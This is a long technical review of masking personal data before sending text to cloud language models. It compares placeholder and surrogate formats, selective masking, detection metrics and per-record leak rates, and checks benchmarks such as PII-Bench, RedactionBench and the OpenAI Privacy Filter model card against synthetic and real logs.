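Numbered placeholders show whether two values are the same, but not how far apart they are. When a task depends on distance, random surrogates are riskier than placeholders because the text looks complete. A model can respond that information is missing when it's given a placeholder, but nothing in the text signals a problem when the real city has been replaced with Bremen. Surrogates chosen to preserve distances solve this, but the masking tool's designer has to know in advance that distance will matter.

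*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the format matters for assistants that remember earlier conversations. A small model on the user's device replaces private details with numbered labels that include the type, such as EMAIL_1. A cloud model stores the masked conversation and answers questions about it, and the device puts the real values back into the answer. The study tested three memory systems with 615 questions about invented users. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and GPT-5.2 graded them.

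| Format | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Three asterisks for every value | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| Numbered labels without a type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
| Numbered labels with a type | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |

On Mem0, the gap fell from 41.9 points with asterisks to 0.7 points with typed, numbered labels. The same local model chose what to mask in both cases, so the cloud provider saw equally few private values. The labels let the memory system tell one value from another, and they let the device restore the originals, which it cannot do when every value becomes the same asterisks. The experiment does not separate these two causes of the improvement.

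Restoration lets the cloud model answer some questions correctly without receiving the masked values they ask for. If a user asks for their landlord's email address, the cloud model can reply with EMAIL_1 and the device can fill in the address. But if the user asks which of two masked cities is closer to home, the model has to reason about the actual values, so restoring them afterwards does not help. The analyst's question about Berlin and Singapore also requires this kind of reasoning.

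Chen and colleagues also varied the share of questions about private details from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the advantage of typed labels over the other formats grew. This fits the formula, because changing the format mostly changes a, and a matters more when p is high.

The gap also depends on the masking tool. When the team used GPT-5.2 instead of their own small model to find the private details, accuracy on Mem0 fell from 67.9% to 32.2% with the same type of label. They attribute the drop to less accurate detection. Errors can also make the gap misleadingly small, since a tool that misses half the identifiers leaves the model more information to use, and one that masked nothing would have a gap of zero. Comparing gaps is therefore fair only between systems that hide about the same amount.

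Supporters of surrogates argue that surrogates keep text more natural than placeholders do. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared the two on 1,123 queries using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. Queries with surrogates scored 94.85% for similarity to the original, against 81.59% for queries with placeholders. But these scores don't measure how the replacements affect the answers. Bremen rates as a good substitute for Singapore because both are cities, even though the swap would reverse the analyst's conclusion.

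Jathanna's system makes an exception for such cases. If someone asks for an open pharmacy near a street address, a false city would produce useless results, so the program keeps the street and shifts the house number by two to eight. The answer stays useful, but the provider learns roughly where the user is. For queries that mention sensitive subjects such as abortion or domestic violence, the program replaces the whole address, even though this makes the answer worse.

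Open-ended requests have no single right answer, so researchers often ask a judge which of two replies is better. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) had a small local model answer both the original and the masked version of each prompt. The same model then judged the answers and preferred the one to the original in 78% of 50 prompts with personal information and 80% of 50 prompts with passwords and other secrets. A judge from a different model family preferred the answer to the original in 75% of 20 prompts and the answer to the masked version in 20%.

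Agyemang and colleagues call this loss of quality modest, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much worse an answer is. If masking had no effect, the judge should choose each version about half the time. A rate of 78% shows that masking usually made the answer worse, but the difference could be anything from one awkward phrase to a useless reply. The team also doesn't specify whether the judge saw the answers before or after the program restored the real values. This matters because a cover letter signed by PERSON_1 looks bad until the program restores the name. The team describes the experiment as preliminary, and both models were much weaker than the cloud models people would normally use.

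### PII-Bench and selective masking

A model needs the places and times to answer the question about Berlin and Singapore, but not the username, so the analyst could mask only the username. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *PII-Bench* around this strategy, which they call query-unrelated masking. In their example, the question is whether a candidate suits a senior research job, and the model needs the candidate's education and work history but not their phone number.

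If E is the set of all identifiers in a text and E_q is the smallest subset needed to answer the query, the ideal system masks everything in E that is not in E_q. To do this, it must find the identifiers and decide which ones the query needs.

The benchmark has 2,842 items with 55 kinds of identifier, such as passport numbers, blood types and credit scores. To write an item about one person, the team drew between 4 and 16 identifiers at random and had a GPT-4 model turn them into a description, such as a résumé or a self-introduction. They then picked one to three of the identifiers and had the model write a query that depended on them without stating them. Other items describe several people. Five professional annotators and the authors checked the results. On average, an item contains 13.3 identifiers, and its query depends on 2.3 of them.

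Shen and colleagues measured the cost of each strategy on 200 of the descriptions, with GPT-4o writing the answers. Their privacy score counts how often the identifiers still appear after masking:

P = 1 − (occurrences of identifiers in the masked text) / (occurrences in the original text)

If a text mentions identifiers 20 times and 3 of those mentions remain, P is 0.85. The utility score, U, measures how close the answer is to the one GPT-4o gave for the unmasked text. It combines a semantic similarity score with ratings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

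| Strategy | Privacy score | Utility score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mask all identifiers | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mask only what the query does not need | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Selective masking has the best average when privacy and utility have equal weight, but masking everything would score higher if privacy counted for more than about 69% of the total. The low utility of full masking also reflects the benchmark's design, in which every query needs at least one identifier, so p is 1. For the court documents in Redakto, p is close to 0, and for an analyst's questions it is probably between the two.

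The privacy score of 0.83 is also close to what the items' design would produce. If a query needs 2.3 of 13.3 identifiers, a system that makes no mistakes hides the other 83%. Real systems do make mistakes, as the benchmark's other results show.

Shen and colleagues presented the work at a major language-processing conference in July 2026, but they ran the commercial models in January and February 2025. Those models located identifiers well, with GPT-4o reaching an F1 of 0.91 on descriptions of one person. GPT-4o did much worse at deciding which identifiers the query needed, with an F1 of 0.63 from a simple prompt and 0.72 from the best prompting method. Graduate students who specialised in data security scored 0.95 on the same task. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of the identifiers to choose from, its score rose to 0.84, so part of the difficulty was naming the exact pieces of text.

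Scores were lower still on harder items. On 200 items chosen for length, identifier density or number of needed identifiers, GPT-4o scored at most 0.46 when it had to name the needed identifiers itself and 0.53 when it could choose from a list. More recent models would probably do better on all of these tests.

The small models did worst, which is unfortunate because they are the ones a company can run on its own machines. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.33 with the simple prompt and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.41, but Qwen's score rose to 0.77 with a list of candidates. A company could therefore use one local program to find the identifiers and a small local model to choose among them.

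The two kinds of mistake that F1 counts equally also differ in how easily the user can spot them. The user will probably notice if a system masks something the query needs, because the answer gets worse, but may never find out if the system leaves unneeded information unmasked.

All the items in the main benchmark are synthetic, so the team built a comparison set called PII-Real, with 100 items based on the public profiles of 20 prominent AI researchers and queries written by people. Models ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.988 on each task, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were also close. For example, GPT-4o's F1 for choosing the needed identifiers with the simple prompt was 0.63 on synthetic items and 0.65 on real ones.

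This is better evidence than most synthetic benchmarks have, but it covers a narrow kind of text. The profiles are biographies that their subjects chose to publish, without the clutter of a server log or a hurried email, and each supplies about five items. The high correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the models differed so much in ability that almost any reasonable test would have ranked them similarly. Shen and colleagues report no privacy or utility scores for the real profiles.

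A system could score well on one of the real items and still leave the person identifiable. The profile contains 16 identifiers, including the person's name, universities, former employers and academic advisers. The query asks how to organise the work of a young company, and the answer key lists two identifiers as necessary, "CEO" and "Moonshot AI". A perfect system would mask the other 14 and earn a privacy score of 0.875, but anyone could still identify the person by looking up who runs Moonshot AI.

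## From detection scores to leaked records

A security team that masks its logs before sending them out wants to know how many will still contain an identifier. Benchmarks usually report the share of identifiers that a tool found, and the two numbers can differ widely. With 92.5% recall on CyberMaskQA, Ministral would leave at least one identifier visible in about half of the items if its misses were independent.

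### Scoring by token, span and record

Suppose a support ticket contains five identifiers: a name (Kiran Patel), an address (14 Elm Street, Leeds), a phone number (0113 496 0482), a username and an IP address. A tool masks all of these except the surname, but labels the phone number as an account number. The table shows how this output scores under five common rules. It counts each word as one token, although the tokens that a model processes are often pieces of text shorter than a word.

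| Unit | What counts as a success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word of an identifier is masked | 10 of 11, or 0.91 |
| Span, overlap | The mask touches the identifier | 5 of 5, or 1.00 |
| Span, exact | The mask covers exactly the identifier | 4 of 5, or 0.80 |
| Span, exact, with type | The mask is exact and the label is right | 3 of 5, or 0.60 |
| Record | Nothing remains visible | 0 of 1 |

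Token scores give long identifiers more weight, so the four-word address counts four times as much as the username. The overlap rule gives full credit for the half-masked name, even though the surname, the half a stranger would find more useful, is still visible. By contrast, requiring the right type lowers the score for the phone number, even though nobody can read it.

Differences of this size also occur in practice. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small open model for finding identifiers has an F1 of 0.842 by token and 0.617 by exact span on CredData, a set of code files containing passwords and other credentials. The model often found part of a credential but put the boundary in the wrong place. An exact-span score counts a mask as wrong whether it misses the last four characters of a password or also covers the closing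 quotation mark, but only the first error exposes part of the password.

Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, scored the same outputs with and without requiring the correct label. A version of the open model Mixtral had a recall of 0.834 when any label was accepted and 0.553 when the label had to match. They also used a leak score that divides the number of unmasked identifier tokens by all the tokens in the output, with 0 as the best result. A tool that masked nothing in a 1,000-word log containing ten one-word identifiers would score 0.01, which is close to the best result.

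### The leak rate per record

A record can be a log, a document or a page, and it leaks if at least one identifier remains. If a tool finds each identifier with probability r and its misses are independent, it finds all n identifiers in a record with probability r^n. Therefore:

leak rate = 1 − r^n

CyberMaskQA has 2,141 labelled identifiers in 250 items, an average of 8.56 per item. With Ministral's recall of 0.925, the leak rate is 1 − 0.925^8.56, or 0.49. The next table gives the rate for other values. The 26-identifier column corresponds to a typical contract or medical letter in one of the tests described below.

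| Recall | 1 identifier | 8.56 identifiers | 26 identifiers | 100 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 7.5% | 49% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 2% | 16% | 41% | 87% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 23% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

To keep leaks to 1% of CyberMaskQA items, a model would need a recall of about 99.88%. The leak rate also varies by topic. Questions about identity and access have about 11 labels each and those about incident response have 6, so the same recall gives a leak rate of 58% for the first group and 37% for the second.

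Sometimes the relevant record is everything the company has sent out about one person. *BRATsynthetic* (2022), a study of surrogates in clinical notes, suggests pooling the identifiers from all of a patient's documents. Ten logs of CyberMaskQA's average size contain about 86 identifiers, and at 92.5% recall the chance of missing at least one is 99.9%.

Misses are rarely independent, however, and recall alone allows a wide range of leak rates. Ministral would miss about 161 of the 2,141 identifiers. If no item had more than one miss, 161 of the 250 items would leak, or 64%. If the misses clustered so tightly that each leaking item lost all its identifiers, only about 19 items would leak, or 7.5%. (This lower figure assumes that all items have the same number of identifiers.)

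Misses cluster when a model misreads a whole file, for example because it doesn't recognise the format. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), an evaluation of a tool for clinical notes, accounts for this by resampling whole notes rather than single identifiers when calculating margins of error. Misses spread out when every record contains one difficult item. Suppose each log has eight identifiers, and a tool always finds seven but finds the eighth, a ticket number, only 40% of the time. Its average recall is 92.5%, and 60% of the logs leak, compared with 46% from the formula.

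Two studies report both recall and the share of leaking records, so the formula can be tested against their results. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) masked 500 synthetic hospital discharge notes in Greek. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) ran several tools on 1,000 synthetic British documents, such as contracts, business letters and discharge summaries. For the British documents, the table's calculation uses one recall value for structured identifiers, such as bank cards, and another for names, addresses and organisations.

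| Tool and test | Identifiers per record | Leak rate from the formula | Observed leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morpheus, Greek notes | 15.9 | 42% | 42.0% |
| Privacy Filter, British documents | 25.8 | 94% | 96.8% |
| GLiNER Guard, British documents | 25.8 | 88% | 83.5% |

The formula comes within 5 percentage points each time. The match for Morpheus may be partly luck, because clustering and spreading push the rate in opposite directions and could have cancelled out. Still, the results suggest that 49% is a more plausible estimate for CyberMaskQA than 7.5% or 64%.

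A leak rate also depends on what counts as a leak. Most of the identifiers that Morpheus missed came from the hospital's letterhead. Only 10.4% of the notes still contained anything linked to the patient, mainly fragments of dates, and three notes (0.6%) contained a complete value, such as a relative's phone number. No patient's full name remained in any note. Privacy Filter's leak rate falls from 96.8% to 81.1% if only whole values count, and to 33.0% if organisations, for which the model has no category, are also excluded.

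### Why one missed name matters so much

A missed name usually does more damage than a missed date. For example, a log might have 40 lines about [USER_ACCOUNT_1] and one more in which the tool left `k_patel` visible. If the device and time in that line fit the others, a reader can link the name to all 41 lines. Numbered placeholders help the reader do this because they show which lines refer to the same account, which is also why they help a model answer questions about masked text.

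Beskorovainyi found errors of this kind in GLiNER Guard, which sometimes masked a person's full name in the body of a document but missed it in the signature. A simple remedy is to mask every copy of a name once the tool has found one. Beskorovainyi's program does this, and it left part of a value visible in only 0.2% of the British documents. However, those documents came from the same generator that Beskorovainyi had used to develop the program.

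Adding a second tool helps much less when both tools miss the same identifiers. If a second tool also missed 7.5% of identifiers, but independently of the first, only 0.56% would get past both, and the leak rate on CyberMaskQA would fall from 49% to about 5%. Morpheus's second layer, which scans the finished text for patterns such as phone numbers, flagged only 2 of the 271 identifiers that the main program had missed. Nearly all the others were names and fragments with no fixed pattern, which the second layer was not designed to find.

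F1 indicates how many records leak even less reliably than recall does, because it also depends on needless masks. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested systems on 500 images of business documents. When GPT-5.5 could run code to crop and enlarge the images, its F1 for locating identifiers rose from 0.090 to 0.249, but the share of pages on which it missed a direct identifier or a reference number fell only from 99.0% to 96.8%. A box had to fit closely around the text to count, so looser boxes might in practice have hidden some of the values counted as missed.

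Leaks can also fall substantially when F1 barely improves. In *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, Brundage (2026) trained models to mask identifiers in real veterinary notes. Adding synthetic training notes raised one model's F1 only from 0.831 to 0.850 but reduced the share of notes with leaks from 6.32% to 4.02%. In another experiment, adding more synthetic notes without any identifiers raised F1 but made leaks more common, because the gain came from precision.

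Brundage's leak rates look low beside the others mainly because 71% of the notes contained no identifier. The overall rate of 6.32% corresponds to about 22% of the notes that did contain one.

### The model card of OpenAI Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop. It reads a text once and assigns each token either to no category or to one of eight, such as private person, account number or secret. OpenAI presents it as one part of a larger privacy system and warns that it is not an anonymisation tool.

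The main result in the model card comes from PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages. Measured by token, the model had a precision of 0.940, a recall of 0.980 and an F1 of 0.960. De Bourcy and colleagues examined the apparent errors and found that many were errors in the dataset. For example, the model had flagged real names that were missing from the dataset's labels.

They therefore used GPT-5.4 to check whether the spans that the model had flagged but the dataset had not labelled were PII. GPT-5.4 identified about 10,000 missing labels in 8,000 examples. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. If the 100 were a random sample, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Excluding the 10,000 spans from the scoring raised precision to 0.968 and F1 to 0.974.

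The individual decisions look sound, but the procedure could only raise the model's score. Unlabelled text was reviewed only where Privacy Filter had flagged something. If a name was missing from the dataset's labels and the model also overlooked it, it was never reviewed or counted as a miss.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labelled identifiers, of which the model finds 980, and 100 that the annotators missed, of which it finds 60. The correction stops counting those 60 as false alarms but leaves recall at 0.980. A full review would also find the 40 that both the annotators and the model missed, which would lower recall to 1,040 out of 1,100, or 0.945.

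De Bourcy and colleagues also checked the opposite case, spans that the dataset labelled but the model did not flag. GPT-5.4's judgments matched people's on only 85% of these, so the team did not correct them. Such corrections would also have raised the model's score, by removing wrong labels from spans it had correctly left unflagged. Only a review of text that neither the dataset nor the model had marked could have lowered the score. A company can review its own logs this way by reading a random sample after masking.

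The card also reports tests on which the model scores much lower. The team generated short English examples in which a cue such as "my home landline number" came before the identifier, after it, or not at all. The table gives overall recall and recall for six of the eight categories.

| Category | No cue | Cue after | Cue before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Name | 0.885 | 0.955 | 0.994 |
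| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.574 | 0.919 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.496 | 0.894 |
| Password or other secret | 0.361 | 0.416 | 0.708 |
| Postal address | 0.214 | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| All eight categories | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.863 |

An email address is recognisable by its form, while a string such as 442 222 47571 could be a phone number or a part number. Some of the misses without a cue are therefore reasonable, and a person might make them too. The figure for postal addresses is more worrying, because the model missed more than half of them even when the text announced that an address was coming. (Elsewhere, the card gives a recall of 0.956 for what seem to be the same English examples with the cue first, and it does not explain the difference.)

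Logs often separate a value from its cue. A CSV file lists its column names only in the first line, so a phone number in line 300 has only other values beside it. Another test in the card suggests that this distance matters. The text defined a word such as "marigold" to mean an account number, and gave the number later. Recall fell as the gap between the definition and the number grew.

### Errors that come from the label policy

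A dataset's label policy is its rules for which spans count as private. A tool that follows a different policy loses points even when it works as intended.

*SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) used language models to build a PII detection dataset of legal questions and medical consultations. The dataset labels only information about the person asking the question, so a tool loses precision if it masks the name of a patient's brother. It also contains unusual kinds of account number, which Privacy Filter often missed.

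De Bourcy and colleagues tested the model on SPY before and after training it on part of the dataset.

| Share of training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962 because the model missed fewer private tokens and masked fewer tokens that SPY does not label as private. Before training, for every 100 tokens that SPY labels as private, the model missed about 20 and masked about 113 others. After training on a tenth of the data, it missed 4 and masked about 4 others. The extra masks mainly reflect the labeling policy, while the missed tokens are real failures to find private data.

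At least three quarters of the improvement in F1 came from better precision. Improving precision alone would have raised F1 to 0.871, achieving 78% of the gain. Improving recall alone would have raised it only to 0.579, leaving 92% of the gain to precision. Some of the original false alarms were probably plain mistakes, so the effect of the policy itself is somewhat smaller.

Finding 16 more of every 100 private tokens protects people, but learning to leave the brother's name visible does not, unless the company wants to protect only the person asking. A company that chose the trained model for its F1 would also be adopting SPY's policy of protecting only that person.

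The unit of scoring also changes the results on SPY. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, counted a prediction as correct only if it had the exact span and the right type, and reported an F1 for Privacy Filter of 0.360 on legal questions and 0.386 on medical ones. They work for a company with a rival model, which scored 0.475 and 0.467. They also used a sample of 200 documents and their own mapping between label sets, so scoring by span may not explain the whole difference from 0.545.

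Fixed lists of types also cause errors because they ignore context. *ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a financial document that links two bank accounts to one company. The company pays an employee's salary into one, so a tool should mask its number. Customers pay insurance premiums into the other, so they need to see its number.

Lee built a dataset of 1,857 synthetic Korean documents around such cases. The labels come from a map of how the people, organisations and values in each document are related. A value may stay visible only if the document links it to something and none of its links is private. By this rule, 1,035 of the landline and service numbers in the dataset need masking and 1,851 do not.

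A tool that masks every phone number would have perfect recall on these numbers, a precision of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.53. With no change in its behaviour, the same tool would have an F1 of 1.00 on a dataset whose authors label every phone number as private.

Lee also tested the rule behind SPY on the same source documents. Four annotators, who could not see the labels, agreed with 26% of the sampled decisions to leave a value visible under that rule, compared with 88% for Lee's own labels. One reason is that in 703 of the 1,857 documents, at least two people's names need masking, and a rule that protects only the author would leave the others exposed.

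Models can learn part of this distinction. A detector that masked every value it recognised as a possible identifier also masked 96% of the mentions that could have stayed visible, and it left 13% of the private ones at least partly readable. For models trained on Lee's documents, both figures were about 1%. On documents from a separate generator, the trained models masked between 11% and 34% of the mentions that could have stayed visible. Lee did not test them on real documents.

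### What detection scores are good for

Detection scores remain useful because a missed identifier is always a masking failure, and such failures are easy to count once the labels exist. Morpheus processed its 500 notes in under half an hour on an ordinary laptop. In a second run, only 65 of 14,661 scored decisions changed, all because the program drew different random surrogates. A developer who changes a rule can therefore see the effect the same day, without recruiting anyone to attack the masked text.

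Detection scores are most informative when researchers report them separately for each type of identifier. Morpheus removed 98.5% of direct identifiers but only 72.9% of hospital names, so its developers know to work on letterheads. On the clinical notes in *SHIELD* (2026), four language models all had a token recall of 0.99 on dates, but one found only 80% of phone-number tokens, while the others found 97% or 98%. An average over all types would have made this weakness much harder to see.

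Developers can use such results to find and fix real faults, as Beskorovainyi did with a masking program. An early version left part of a value visible in 15.5% of British test documents. A later round of tests revealed that it was masking only part of addresses and organisation names, so Beskorovainyi changed it to mask them in full. On the next set of 1,000 documents, the rate was 0.6%. All the sets came from one generator, so the program may do worse on other text.

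Researchers who have calculated recall can also count leaking records without running the model again, since both calculations require only the masked outputs and the labels. Gaddi and colleagues could use their existing outputs to replace the 49% estimate for Ministral with the actual percentage.

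## Synthetic test items compared with real logs and documents

Most masking benchmarks consist of synthetic text, written by a program or a language model. A tool's score on such text is a useful guide to how it will perform on a company's own logs only if it does about as well on both. The few direct comparisons suggest that tools usually do worse on real text. In one test, however, a safeguard failed on synthetic items but worked on real ones.

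### What real logs contain

Aghili, Li and Khomh (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, examined 25 public log datasets from web servers, supercomputers, phones and other systems. They sampled 2,000 lines from each dataset and recorded the kinds of values in those lines. They also asked 45 people who work with software logs which of these values they considered sensitive.

| Kind of value | Datasets that contain it | Respondents who call it sensitive |
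|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 25 of 25 | 18% |
| IP address | 20 of 25 | 86% |
| File path | 18 of 25 | 52% |
| IDs of processes, jobs, devices and so on | 18 of 25 | 43% |
| Host name | 11 of 25 | 59% |
| Configuration details | 9 of 25 | 18% |
| URL | 6 of 25 | 39% |
| MAC address (a device's hardware address) | 2 of 25 | 82% |
| Username | 2 of 25 | 20% |

The username count is probably too low, because usernames also occur inside other values. For example, the file path `/user/root/rand/_temporary/part-00742` in the paper contains the account name `root`. On an employee's computer, that part of the path would often be the employee's username.

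Host names can also contain identifiers. A line from one server's login records lists the remote machine as `ec2-52-80-34-196.cn-north-1.compute.amazonaws.com.cn`. Amazon builds such names from the machine's IP address, here 52.80.34.196, and `cn-north-1` places the machine in Beijing. A rule that looks for four numbers separated by dots would miss this address because hyphens separate the numbers. The same line has two username fields, both empty, so a tool that uses field names as cues would find the cues but no usernames.

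Configuration details, such as processor models and Linux versions, can help an attacker find weaknesses. Of 58 papers on log privacy that Aghili and colleagues reviewed, 59% treated IP addresses as sensitive, but only 9% treated configuration details as sensitive and 7% file paths.

Organisations seldom publish their logs, mainly because they fear exposing private data. In 2006, for example, the internet company AOL published 20 million searches after removing users' names, and readers identified several people from what they had searched for. Masking logs before publishing them makes them useless for testing a masking tool, because the identifiers are gone.

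Published logs are therefore a poor sample. Some are very old, such as a web server's records from August 1995, and owners are more willing to release logs they consider harmless. A username appears on every line of the analyst's VPN log, but Aghili and colleagues found usernames in only two public datasets. They warn that their findings may not apply to the logs of companies or governments.

### How generated items differ

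Generated items usually contain a few identifiers each, while real documents can contain dozens. Brynjólfsson and colleagues report medians of 3 to 7 labelled spans per item in three popular synthetic datasets, against 108 in their own benchmark, RedactionBench. Such counts depend on the method. *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking* (Acharya and Shrestha, 2025) reports about 13 masks per English text in the collection where Brynjólfsson and colleagues report a median of 3. The 108 spans also include text that does not always need masking, and one IP address can count as several spans.

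The difference would matter for leaks even if only a quarter of the 108 spans, or 27, were separate identifiers that needed masking. A tool with 98% recall and independent misses would leak at least one identifier from 42% of such documents, compared with 6% of items containing three identifiers.

Generated items also tend to include a cue right before the identifier, such as "my phone number is". Logs often lack these cues, and Privacy Filter found far fewer identifiers without them. Local naming schemes cause similar trouble, because a tool from outside the company lacks the context that lets an employee recognize `LAB-SEQ-07` as a machine.

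The same value also recurs in real logs, sometimes in several forms. The analyst's log might contain `k_patel` as a username, as part of an email address and as a folder in a file path, and a tool has to recognise all three. Respondents in the survey by Aghili and colleagues named consistent replacement as one of their main technical problems, especially in large logs that arrive in real time.

A generator of synthetic test items produces only the types of identifier on its list, and it often makes rare types too common. PII-Bench, for example, draws at random from 55 types, so a blood type may be as likely to appear as a phone number. In real logs, most identifiers belong to a few types, but occasionally one is of a type that nobody thought to list.

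Invented values also have patterns. Brynjólfsson and colleagues noticed that language models overuse certain names, such as Priya and Okafor, and invent passwords containing `abc123`, phone numbers with the fictional 555 exchange, and events that happen on the hour. Models also avoid repeating digits. A random ten-digit number has only a 1 in 2,756 chance of using every digit once, yet the team saw such numbers often enough to write a rule against them. A tool trained on such data could score well by recognising these patterns, which would not help it with real values.

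### RedactionBench

RedactionBench, which Brynjólfsson and colleagues released in June 2026, tries to combine real documents with safe identifiers. Each of its 200 documents represents a different genre, such as a jury summons or a firewall log, and the longest run to ten pages. For 101 of them, the team started from a real document, usually a public form or a sample from a government or company website, and filled it with invented identifiers. They kept some of the disorder left by extracting text from PDFs and corrected patterns that would reveal the identifiers as invented.

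The other 99 documents are synthetic, including all 17 logs, so RedactionBench does not test masking on real logs. Brynjólfsson and colleagues explain that every public log dataset they found had "only benign content". This is hard to reconcile with the IP addresses in 20 of the 25 datasets above, unless they meant that the logs lacked passwords, keys and other secrets.

The labels divide each document into three kinds of text. Mandatory items, such as API keys, are unsafe to share in any context. Whether contextual items need masking depends on who will read the document. For example, the figures in a quarterly report are harmless unless a heading marks the report as an internal memo. Everything else is harmless text that a tool should not mask.

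The formula for the R-Score, the benchmark's measure, is:

R-Score = mandatory items covered / (number of mandatory items + penalties)

A half-masked mandatory item counts as half. Contextual items carry no penalty if the tool masks them completely or not at all, but a partial mask incurs a penalty equal to the share left visible. Masking harmless text incurs a penalty of 1 point, or 2 if the mask covers a whole stretch of at least three characters between labelled items.

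Suppose a short log has four mandatory items and two contextual ones, and a tool treats them as follows.

| Text | What the tool masks | Added to the top | Added to the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username (mandatory) | All of it | 1 | 1 |
| Email address (mandatory) | All of it | 1 | 1 |
| IP address (mandatory) | All of it | 1 | 1 |
| Password (mandatory) | 6 of 12 characters | 0.5 | 1 |
| Team name (contextual) | All of it | 0 | 0 |
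| Host name (contextual) | 6 of 10 characters | 0 | 0.4 |
| One word in a harmless sentence | All of it | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 5.4 |

The R-Score is 3.5/5.4, or 0.65. The F1 for the same output could be 0.55 if only exact matches with the mandatory items count, or 0.92 if any overlap counts and the contextual items are also treated as identifiers. An R-Score therefore can't be compared with an F1 from another benchmark. Privacy Filter has an F1 of 0.96 on one synthetic dataset and an average R-Score of 0.58 on RedactionBench, but we can't conclude from these scores that it does worse on realistic documents.

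Comparisons within the benchmark are safer. Of the 35 model entries, the table gives average R-Scores for two small models that a company could run itself and two large commercial ones.

| Documents | Privacy Filter | Gretel GLiNER | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Medical | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Emails | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
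| Code | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Terminal sessions | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Logs | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| All 200 documents | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Three of the four models did worst on logs. Gretel's model did slightly worse on data and configuration files, at 0.35, than on logs. The highest score on logs was Claude's 0.44. Privacy Filter beat Gretel's model overall but lost to it on logs. A security team that chose between them by overall score might pick the wrong one for logs, although 17 logs are too few to be sure.

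Privacy Filter scored 0.78 on legal documents, which began as real ones, and 0.23 on synthetic logs. The format of the logs, rather than their being synthetic, seems to be the main difficulty, because Privacy Filter scored above 0.60 on both emails and code, which are also synthetic. Real logs might be harder or easier than the synthetic ones.

Readers also can't tell from a low R-Score alone whether a tool masked too much or too little. In the example above, a tool that masked the entire log would cover all four mandatory items. If the log had seven harmless stretches, the tool would incur 14 points in penalties and score 4/18, or 0.22. That is almost the same as Privacy Filter's average on logs, but the tool would leak nothing. Another tool could get the same score by missing most of the identifiers. A company worried about exposure would therefore also need the recall on mandatory items.

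To check these labels, 85 US adults with university degrees masked documents in windows of up to 25 lines. They masked 89.4% of mandatory items and 47.7% of contextual ones, and left 94.1% of harmless stretches unmasked. Individual rates for contextual items varied widely, with some people masking nearly all of them and others almost none. Two people who saw the same contextual item disagreed about 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory items.

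These results support the decision not to penalize either choice on contextual items. They also suggest that a company has to settle its own policy before scores mean anything, since its staff will probably disagree. The study left out logs, code and other technical files because they require expert knowledge, so RedactionBench has no human baseline for logs.

### Tests on messy and real text

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect of untidy writing more directly. They wrote ten templates with correct punctuation and clear boundaries, and 56 that imitate seven kinds of messy text:

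- run-on text without punctuation
- casual chat
- ambiguous words, such as a manager called Alexa at Amazon
- abbreviations
- several types of identifier in one line
- typing errors
- a mixture of English and Spanish

They filled both sets with false personal details from the program Faker, which gave 100 clean examples and 560 messy ones. They then tested spaCy, a standard language-processing library; Presidio, Microsoft's masking tool, which combines fixed patterns with spaCy; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model.

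| Detector | F1, clean → messy | Recall, clean → messy | Recall on locations, clean → messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 0.755 → 0.691 | 0.853 → 0.706 | 0.725 → 0.457 |
| Presidio | 0.818 → 0.762 | 0.893 → 0.780 | 0.725 → 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.921 → 0.848 | 0.917 → 0.787 | 0.938 → 0.471 |

F1 fell by only 6 or 7 points, but the share of missed identifiers at least doubled for every detector. Qwen's rose from 8.3% to 21.3%. F1 fell less than recall because precision hardly changed. Detection declined least for identifiers with a rigid format, and Presidio found every social security number and IP address in both sets. It missed email addresses written out in words, such as "john at gmail dot com".

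Some of Qwen's misses would not have exposed anything. The scoring required a label of the right type, and Qwen often labelled credit card numbers as social security numbers or included a city in a longer street address. A masking tool would have hidden the text either way. But Qwen returned unreadable output for 14 of the messy examples, and a tool that relied on it would have masked nothing in those.

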